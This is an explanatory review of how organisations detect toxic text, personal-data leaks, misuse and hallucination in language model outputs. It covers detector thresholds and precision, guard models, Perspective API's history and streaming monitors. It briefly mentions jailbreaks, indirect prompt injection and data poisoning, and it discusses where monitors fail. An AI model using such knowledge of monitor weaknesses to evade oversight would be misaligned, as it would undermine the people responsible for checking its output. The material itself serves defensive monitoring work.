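# Detecting toxic text, leaked personal data, malicious activity and hallucination in language model outputs, and tracing their causes

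## The four failures and what a flag means

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Organisations that run these models, whether they built them or rent them for their own products, monitor the output for four kinds of failure: toxic text, leaked personal data, help given to malicious activity, and hallucination, which is false or unsupported text presented as fact. Tests before release can miss these failures because a model can give different answers to the same input, and real users bring situations that a controlled test leaves out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to keep measuring after release. This review for the US standards agency NIST draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and describes the field's methods and terms as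 still unsettled.

Here, a flag is a detector's report that a piece of text or an account may show one of the four failures. A monitor is any system that reads a deployed model's traffic or internal state and raises flags. An exchange is a user's input together with the model's response.

### What each failure is, and what evidence it needs

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes the free comment-scoring service Perspective API, defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. If a user types "hello. How are you?" and the model replies "Human, you dumb and smell bad," a reader can see the problem without looking up a fact or knowing who the user is. The text alone is often enough to judge toxicity, but readers do disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*,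 Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic. A detector trained on one group's labels will therefore be somewhat inaccurate for another group.

Personal data is information that identifies a person, such as a name with an address, a phone number or an account number. It leaks when it reaches someone who should not have it. For example, a shop's chatbot leaks personal data if it answers a customer's question about a late parcel with a different customer's name and home address. Giving the same address to the person who lives there would not be a leak. A detector can find an address in the text, but establishing a leak requires a record of whose address it is and who received it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*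 (2024) also covers sensitive information that a model may infer by combining scattered sources, which can harm the person even when the inference is wrong.

Malicious activity is hard to detect because it depends on intent. A fraudster and a company that trains its staff to recognise fraud might both ask, in the same words, for an email in which a bank tells customers to confirm their details through a link. In *SITO*, a test of a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users, Tuzhykov (2026) had to label cases by who was speaking. A scammer's message counts as harmful, a bank's genuine warning about the same scam does not, and a victim's account counts only if the scam is still going on.

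Detecting misuse can also require a history of requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps logs from its most capable tier for 30 days because, it argues, the most sophisticated misuse is spread across many tasks, sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives the example of a stolen access key, where each request looks ordinary on its own.

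NIST calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it to include false content stated with confidence, as well as output that departs from the input or contradicts something the model produced earlier. For example, a model might summarise a patient's record and add a drug allergy that the record never mentions. The summary reads well, so finding the error requires evidence from outside it, in this case the record. A detector can check whether a summary is supported by its source or whether it is true. A summary that repeats a mistake in the record passes the first check but fails the second, so a team needs to know which check its detector makes.

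A detector can flag a response for the wrong failure. In a demonstration by the startup WhyLabs, a user types "I feel sad" and the model replies with a telephone number to call. A pattern that matches phone numbers flags the reply as possible sensitive information. But WhyLabs' *Safeguarding and Monitoring Large Language Model (LLM) Applications* (2023) describes the number as clearly inaccurate, so the fault is closer to a hallucination than to a leak.

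### Where a monitor sits and what it can do

The same demonstration shows the two most common positions for a check, before and after the model. A classifier first scores the prompt for toxicity. If the score is above 0.8, the application returns a stock reply and never calls the model, which also saves the cost of a response. Otherwise the model generates an answer, and a second check scores it for toxicity and searches it for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If the answer fails, the application replaces it with "I cannot answer the question" and queues the original so that a person can later work out what went wrong. The application returned the model's answer for only one of the four test prompts, "hello".

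Monitoring the input makes it possible to act before any harm occurs, but it requires predicting what the model will do. An output monitor doesn't need to predict this, but it may lack the question needed to interpret the reply. A reply such as "yes, mix the two" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked, so the monitor needs the whole exchange to tell which.

Monitoring is broadest when it covers a whole account. Microsoft's *Risks safety monitor* lists users whose requests together form a pattern of abuse. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) recommends this method for behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate", such as an automated influence operation.

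Developers also choose when a monitor runs. A monitor that runs before delivery has to work while the user waits, and many products display a response as the model generates it, so part of a bad answer may already be on the screen by the time it is flagged. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes a streaming mode that checks text in near real time to reduce the delay. A monitor that reads logs afterwards can take longer, use more compute per item and compare weeks of traffic, but it can't withdraw an answer that someone has already read. Many systems use both kinds, and some run a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first sends on.

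When a monitor raises a flag, the operator can block the response, redact part of it, warn the user, log the event or send it to a person. Redaction suits personal data because removing one span (the exact text a detector marks, such as a phone number) usually leaves the rest usable. It does little when a whole answer rests on a false premise. Microsoft's filters can block text at a chosen severity or only annotate it. When an Anthropic classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can steer the reply rather than block it, by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request). Anthropic also warns account holders and, in severe cases, terminates their accounts.

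Customers care a good deal about who reviews flagged text. In the process described in Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, authorised Microsoft employees read flagged prompts and responses and confirm or correct the classification. Banks and other regulated firms objected to similar outside review at Anthropic. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and the flags go to the customer, whose staff must deal with them.

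WhyLabs built its demonstration on LangKit, an open-source toolkit. According to VentureBeat's *WhyLabs launches LangKit to make large language models safe and responsible*, LangKit gathered the measures that WhyLabs' customers were already using on language models. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Features* lists toxicity, patterns for personal data, similarity to known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) and the relevance of a response to its prompt. The company's platform charted these measures over time on one dashboard. WhyLabs has since closed and made its platform open source, and its founders now work at Apple, as GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* reports.

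### Recall, precision and rare failures

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Four measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real failures.
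- AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random failure above a random harmless item, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one kind of item only, failures or harmless items. Precision mixes the two, and so it depends on how common failures are. If a fraction *p* of exchanges are harmful, the detector's recall is *R* and its false positive rate is *F*, then

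precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector with a recall of 90%. It flags 90 of the 100. How many harmless exchanges it flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags (about) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |
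| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, eleven flags in twelve are wrong, because the detector flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges and there are only 100 failures to catch. If it caught all 100 at the same false positive rate, precision would only rise from 8.3% to 9.1%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. The detector is very good for choosing what people read, since a reviewer who reads the 1,090 flagged exchanges finds 90 of the 100 harmful ones and would most likely find none in 1,090 random exchanges. But automatically closing flagged accounts would punish about eleven innocent users for every guilty one.

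Even for review, people will tolerate only so many false flags. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large software services, warns that staff who get too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including real ones. In one of its examples, the team behind Bigtable, a Google storage system, spent so long sorting through alerts that it often missed the problems affecting users, and it eventually turned its email alerts off.

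Published scores can hide all this because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of failures than real traffic does. Tuzhykov's study, which the software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for, used 2,332 artificial messages, about half of them harmful. On the English messages, precision ranged from 95.7% to 100% across categories of harm. Tuzhykov then recalculated precision for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, using the pessimistic end of each margin of error, and the range was 8.3% to 20.0%.

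The small sample size accounts for much of that drop. In three of the six categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages, but each category had little more than a hundred of them. Zero false flags in a sample that small is consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 3.2%. By the same calculation, a team that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs nearly 4,000 harmless examples with no false flags.

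The assumed share of failures deserves as much scrutiny as the detector, because precision depends on both. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions, computes precision as if 8% of cases were bad. It takes that figure from the rate of malicious user queries and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the detector in the example above, with its false positive rate of 0.1%, would have a precision of almost 99%. *PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. To reach 70% among the million exchanges in the example, the detector could flag only about one harmless exchange in 26,000.

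AUC needs care for a different reason. It summarises a detector's performance across every possible threshold, whereas a product uses one decision rule. In Tuzhykov's English test, the risk score for gambling harm had an AUC of 1.000, meaning that every harmful message scored above every harmless one and a single threshold could have separated them. The service still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages, because Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended some action, and it recommended none for those messages.

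### Where a root cause can lie

Practitioners at workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that it is often unclear what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly. One answer is to fix whatever produced it. The Google chapter separates the symptom (what is broken) from the cause (why). In one of its examples, which fits language models well, private content becomes readable by everyone because a software update dropped the access rules. For a flagged output, the root cause is the earliest factor a team can change to stop the failure from recurring, and there may be more than one.

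Suppose a monitor flags a phone number in the reply of a shop's chatbot. The cause could lie in any of six places.

| Place | What might have happened | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | The user pasted in their own number and asked for a tidier message, or used a jailbreak to get someone else's | None in the first case; stronger refusals in the second |
| Supplied documents | The chatbot's search fetched another customer's order | Limit the search to the user's own orders |
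| The system prompt | A developer left a manager's mobile number in the instructions | Delete it |
| Serving software | A fault sent one customer's reply to another | Repair the fault |
| Training | The number was in the training text and the model memorised it | Remove it from the data and retrain, or filter the output |
| The detector | The "phone number" is an order reference | Correct the pattern |

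The flagged text could be identical in all six cases, so a team can't tell from the text alone which one applies. It also needs the recorded prompt, documents and software version. It can then test a suspicion by replay, which means running the recorded request again with one condition changed.

Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, or tamper with the data a model learns from, which NIST calls data poisoning. In both cases, the user whose exchange raised the flag may have done nothing wrong.

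What counts as the root cause also depends on what the investigator can change. Anthropic trains its own models, so its safeguards team can respond to a flag by adjusting the system prompt or having changes made to the reward models, which score a model's answers during training. A company that rents a model cannot retrain it. If the model has memorised a phone number, the earliest thing the company can change is its own filter or its choice of supplier.

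Of the possible causes, the detector is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to forget. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages to the same version of the service three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run. The service also caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm in progress. Those figures come from runs that left out a setting the service offers for such reports, so some of the misses may be due to how the customer set up the detector.

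## Toxicity: from comment scores to written policies, 2017 to 2026

For years, the standard tool for measuring toxic output from language models was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help moderators find abusive comments in newspaper comment sections. It was free and returned a score between 0 and 1 for a short text in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. The service closes on 31 December 2026, but many of its problems recur in the detectors that developers use now.

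### What a Perspective score means

Perspective's classifier learned from comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw's public definition, given earlier, says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive someone away. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in the training data, despite falling outside the published definition.

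A score of 0.8 expresses the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless texts are equally common, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. It is easily misread as a measure of severity or as the share of readers who would object to the comment. Most forums don't have that even split. If 0.8 were an exact probability under the even split, and one comment in fifty on a forum were toxic, only about 8% of the comments with that score would be toxic.

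Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. It also processes only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for a short comment, but a chatbot's answer that turns abusive in its third paragraph could get a low toxicity score.

### How a comment tool came to grade language models

In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, describes how developers came to use Perspective on language models. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington released RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark (a standard test) that measures how readily a model produces toxic text. It consists of sentence openings meant to draw out toxic continuations. A developer has the model complete each opening, then scores the completions with Perspective.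 Vasserman said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. Developers could also run Perspective over their training data and remove what it flagged, so that a model had less toxic text to learn from.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques. Of the other 223, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The last three groups, 140 papers in all, used Perspective to measure toxicity, so its errors passed into their results.

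Some of those errors came from updates. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the classifier, since slurs and coded language change, but it didn't provide version numbers or a change log, so users couldn't tell which version had produced a score. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could easily have mistaken a change in the detector for the effect of its own safety work.

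Another problem was that developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the trained model. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in some dialect. Filtering removes those sentences, so the model learns less of the dialect. Perspective then gives the model a good score for avoiding the dialect, which makes the filtering mistake look like a success. Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on how the papers used the tool and have not measured the size of the effect.

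### Dialect, identity and language

Perspective makes mistakes of this kind. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Vasserman, people online harass certain groups so often that words such as "gay" and "Muslim" frequently appear alongside abuse, and a model may come to treat the words themselves as toxic. To address this, Jigsaw added training examples that use the words in harmless contexts. Later studies still found that Perspective disproportionately flags LGBTQIA+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English. Academic classifiers also over-flag African-American English.

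Perspective also misses abuse. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. But it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a platform that applied one threshold to all three languages would flag too much German and too little Hindi. *Toxic Bias* (2023), which examines the German results, also cites evidence that writers can substantially lower a message's score by using well-known antisemitic codes.

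The cause of the dialect bias is still unknown. The raters may have been unfamiliar with African-American English, their instructions may have been poor, or the sample of texts may have been skewed. Each problem would need a different fix. Kumar and colleagues' survey, described earlier, showed that ratings depend on who gives them, but Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. Jigsaw did publish more about Perspective, including the "gay man" failure, than most competitors published about their tools. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, the amount of criticism Perspective received is not evidence that it was worse than tools outsiders can't inspect.

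Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to use these scores as a fixed baseline for comparison, but they won't be able to score new text with Perspective.

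### How a guard model works

Many developers now use guard models instead. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether text breaks a policy. It usually covers a list of harms that includes hate and harassment.

OpenAI's moderation classifier, described in a 2022 paper, follows the same approach as Perspective, though it has separate categories for harms such as hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. To build this kind of classifier, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from the labels. The policy is never part of the classifier's input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

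Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, has the policy in its prompt. It is a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), further trained on safety examples in six categories. A check works like this:

1. The operator writes a policy as a list of categories, with a description of what each one forbids.
2. The operator's software puts the policy, the user's message and the chatbot's response into one prompt.
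3. The guard model generates a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category.
4. The software blocks the response, logs it or lets it through.

The probability that the guard model assigns to the word "safe" can also serve as a score, so the operator can set a threshold.

A guard model that has learned one list of harms may be nearly useless for a different policy. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of guard models on DynaBench, a benchmark of user-defined rules. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has a built-in list of harms, caught 2.25% of the violations. The low rate is understandable, because breaking a shop's rule against discussing competitors, for example, isn't harmful in any general sense. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for user-written rules, caught 68.9%. Feng and colleagues train their own guard on pairs of examples that have the same recorded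 behaviour but differ in one permission in the policy. Its 4-billion-parameter version classified 71.8% of the DynaBench cases correctly, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, goes further by letting operators write any policy themselves, such as a game forum's rule on posts about cheating. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It comes in two versions, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to apply several policies at once and an answer counted only if every judgement was right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, while the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

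The two sizes did about equally well on simpler tests. OpenAI reports F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Both versions had an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation set. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, the smaller version scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%.

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow to run on all content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform it. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to pick out relevant content, and its internal version of the model, Safety Reasoner, judges only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. The written reasoning is also an imperfect explanation of why content was flagged, because it can include rules that aren't in the policy.

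### Small encoders that return every label at once

Generating a verdict token by token is a slow way to choose from a fixed list of labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an encoder, a model that processes the whole text at once and generates nothing. GLiGuard lists the possible labels before the text, with a marker in front of each. The encoder processes labels and text together, so its activations at each marker reflect how well that label fits the text. A small network converts these activations into a score for each label. A single pass can show whether the exchange is safe, whether the response is a refusal, and which of 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies are present.

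GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters. In its developers' tests, it averaged an F1 of 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on responses, while the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters reached 89.4% and 84.1%. GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds, depending on text length, compared with more than 420 milliseconds at every length for Qwen3Guard-8B.

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) built a similar family of encoders and retested GLiGuard alongside larger guards. The scores below are macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and harmful items), averaged over 12 tests. The times are medians for 1,024-token texts.

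| Guard model | Design | Average macro F1 | Time per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | Generates a verdict | 0.806 | 98 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 0.805 | 26 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | Generates a verdict | 0.790 | 309 ms |
| WildGuard (7B) | Generates a verdict | 0.765 | 243 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Generates a verdict | 0.746 | 91 ms |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | Encoder | 0.691 | 29 ms |
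| Opir-edge | Encoder | 0.624 | 9 ms |

GLiGuard does much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and its speed advantage is smaller. At 1,024 tokens, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 486 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-8B, five times the figure in the table. Stepanov and Smechov ran that model with vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, which may explain part of the difference. An operator choosing between these models would benefit from timing them on its own servers.

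Opir's scores also need careful interpretation. Its training data included parts of the Aegis 2 and WildGuard training sets. The large version scored 0.93 and 0.98 on the matching prompt tests, but 0.61 on OpenAI's moderation set, below all the larger guards. Opir-edge, built on an encoder with 32 million parameters, is very fast but scored only 0.43 on ToxicChat's toxicity labels.

Alarming words in harmless text can still mislead classifiers. GLiGuard's lowest score for classifying responses was 74.3%, on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WildGuard scored 94.7% on the same test. One reason for GLiGuard's low score is a rule that lets any predicted harm category override a "safe" verdict. The rule improved detection on HarmBench, a set of adversarial attacks, but surface cues sometimes triggered it on XSTest.

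### Scores under a limit on false flags

Most of these comparisons use each model's default verdict, but a team with a few reviewers needs to know how much a guard catches when false flags are limited. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) measured performance both ways in November 2026. Iris, a guard from the company Reflection, returns 14 harm scores in one pass. It has 28.7 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active per token. For the "caught" columns, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items.

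| Model | F1, requests | Caught, requests | F1, responses | Caught, responses | Compute (Iris = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 80.3% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 81.3% | 48.3% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 78.6% | 39.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
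| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 71.0% | 65.7% | 2.0 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with the policy, nearly ties with Iris on F1 for requests but catches far fewer harmful requests when at most 5% of safe ones may be flagged. After long reasoning, its scores are almost always near 0 or 1. By default it flags 8.6% of safe requests, and a threshold strict enough to bring that down to 5% also discards many real violations. With the limit at 10%, DeepSeek catches 87.3% of harmful requests and Iris 88.6%. Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful responses with less reasoning, 57.2% at its low-effort setting and 39.5% at the high setting in the table.

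In the hate and harassment category, Iris caught 85.0% of requests and 94.9% of responses, while the best other models caught 78.8% and 81.4%. The category had only 59 harmful responses, so each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the response figure.

Reflection wrote both the benchmark and the policy. Iris learned that policy in training, while most of the other models applied it from the prompt. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged an F1 of 81.6% and Shieldstral 81.9%. All the tests were in English. A 5% limit on false positives is also high for live traffic. In the earlier example of 100 harmful exchanges in a million, a detector that caught 93 of them would also flag about 50,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.2%.

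### Specialist vocabulary

Guard models can miss harm that depends on professional knowledge, much as Perspective missed antisemitic codes. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure "high haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user may be asking how to mislead investors.

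Researchers built the dataset for ExpGuard by collecting 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and having GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. Experts in those fields labelled a test set of 2,275 examples. ExpGuard, trained on the rest of the data, outperformed WildGuard on that test set by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. Some of the gain may come from the training and test examples sharing a source, so it may be smaller on prompts from real users, who write differently from GPT-4o.

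Some cases remain debatable even for experts. One prompt labeled harmful in the dataset is a request for instructions on arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit. According to the accompanying explanation, which refers to the bookmakers' terms of service, this "isn't always illegal." A general chatbot probably shouldn't block the question, though a bank might well want to.

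### What formal verification can and cannot guarantee

A test covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a toxicity classifier flags every input in a given region. They do this only for the classifier's last step, after it has turned the text into a list of activations, *x*. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a larger score.

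The team takes the activations for 10,000 texts known to be toxic and draws a box around them, so that activation *i* lies between a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ. Each activation can vary independently within the box, so the smallest possible sum is

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

If the score for *z*_min is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box. The calculation is exact and very quick.

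Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of them passed. Whether the team used one large box or several small ones, every configuration contained a point that the classifier would let through. Such a point may not correspond to any real text, and the team has no way to turn it back into words. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, and these are real misses. But a single box that encloses a missed text is bound to fail, and an ordinary test would have found the same miss.

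A second method replaces the box with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the toxic activations, and calculates the share of their mass that lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, but it doesn't track accuracy. On 200 separate texts, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic ones and had an AUC of 0.99, while GPT-2's AUC was 0.82. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share from 55% to 100%, but its precision on the 200 texts fell from 93% to 63%.

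So verification can prove that the last layer handles a given region correctly, but it gives no assurance about earlier layers or about kinds of abuse missing from the examples used to draw the region.

### Limiting false alarms while the text is still being generated

It is easier to guarantee a limit on false alarms than to guarantee that a monitor detects all toxic text. Such a limit matters most when the monitor checks a response during generation, because every check is another chance to interrupt a harmless answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt 39% of harmless 500-token responses.

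Scoring every token also slows the model's output. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the average time per token from 18.8 to 21.1 milliseconds, which adds about 2.4 seconds to a response of 1,024 tokens.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set one threshold, λ, for the whole response. At each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the response is safe so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below λ. Whether a harmless response sets off an alarm therefore depends only on its lowest estimate.

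To choose λ, the operator collects *n* harmless responses and records the lowest estimate for each. If *k* of these fall below λ, then *k* of the *n* responses would have caused a false alarm. The operator picks the largest λ for which

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 999 responses and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 49. With a limit of 0.1%, the same 999 responses allow no false alarms at all, and a smaller sample could not support that limit. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the chance that the sample was a lucky one.

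This keeps the false alarm rate below ε on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. A stricter version keeps it below ε for all but a small, chosen share of samples, but this requires a lower λ and leads to more misses. Both versions assume that future traffic resembles the sample, so the guarantee can fail with a new group of users or a new product. The limit applies to harmless responses as a whole. If 5% of them are in a dialect that the verifier misjudges, the monitor could interrupt half of those and still meet an overall limit of 5%, provided it rarely interrupted the rest. An operator who wants the limit to hold for each group has to calibrate and check each group separately.

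In the team's July 2026 experiments, the monitor's performance depended heavily on the verifier. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful responses using a small verifier trained on that dataset to judge harm token by token. It caught fewer than 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, where the verifier was Llama Guard, which isn't trained to judge unfinished conversations. False alarms stayed within the limit in both cases, but the guarantee alone doesn't show that a monitor is useful, because one that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

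In a separate test on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues changed only the signal. One version used a model trained to check each step of a solution, and the other used the generating model's own token probabilities, which required almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the step checker detected more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the token probabilities detected about half.

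The team also compared its single threshold with a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for every step. On the mathematics problems, the elaborate method caught more of the wrong solutions but raised its alarms much later. The single threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through the answer, early enough to stop the rest.

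## Finding personal data in text: from patterns to trained span detectors, 2018 to 2026

Phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses have regular shapes, so a program can find many of them with written rules. Names and postal addresses vary too much for that, and a string of nine digits could be a passport number or an order reference. Newer detectors learn from labelled examples to use the surrounding words in such cases. Both kinds of detector mark spans of personal data rather than classifying the text as a whole.

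### How Presidio combines patterns with context

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft began in 2018, is a common baseline for rule-based detection. The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* processes a text in this order:

1. A language-processing model splits the text into words and reduces each to its dictionary form.
2. A set of recognisers searches the text. Each returns the spans it finds, with a type and a confidence score.
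3. A context step raises the score of a span if a related word, such as "passport", is nearby.
4. The program drops duplicates, spans that score below the threshold, and any value on the operator's list of allowed strings, such as a shop's own phone number.

The default threshold is 0, so an operator who doesn't set one gets every match, however low its score. Presidio can also record how it produced each match, which helps a team trace a false flag to the rule that caused it.

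Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the detection method for each type of data. US passport numbers and Social Security numbers both have nine digits, and Presidio has no checksum for either, so the choice between them depends largely on nearby words. The default check for nearby words matches only single words, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*. Names have no useful pattern, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks the people, places and organisations in a text. Presidio's March 2026 release can also use a language model as a detector.

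Detectors identify card numbers with a pattern and a checksum. PCI SSC, the card industry's standards body, describes the checksum, called the Luhn formula, in *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012). The formula doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these values to the skipped digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

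In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + (7 × 2) = 22. The other eight digits are 1s and add 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

The number passes the check, but PCI SSC points out that the formula can't show whether a bank has issued it or whether it is active. This one is a Visa test number that the payment company Cybersource lists for use only in its sandbox, where no real payments take place. A chatbot helping a developer test a checkout page might well print it, and flagging the reply for containing a card number would be a false alarm. The *Credit card number* rule in Microsoft's Purview compliance product skips reserved test numbers for this reason.

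The checksum also accepts one random number in ten, because only one final digit is valid for any given first 15. Among 10,000 random 16-digit order references, about 1,000 would pass. A pattern that checks the opening digits removes many of these, but Presidio by default gives full confidence to any that remain, regardless of the surrounding words. Spreadsheets and logs full of long numbers can therefore produce many false positives.

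### Detectors that take the category names as input

An ordinary named-entity model has a fixed list of categories. GLiNER, a family of encoders from 2024, takes the category names as input along with the text. If the operator supplies "passport number" or "home address", the model marks the spans that fit. GLiGuard, described earlier, does something similar with safety labels.

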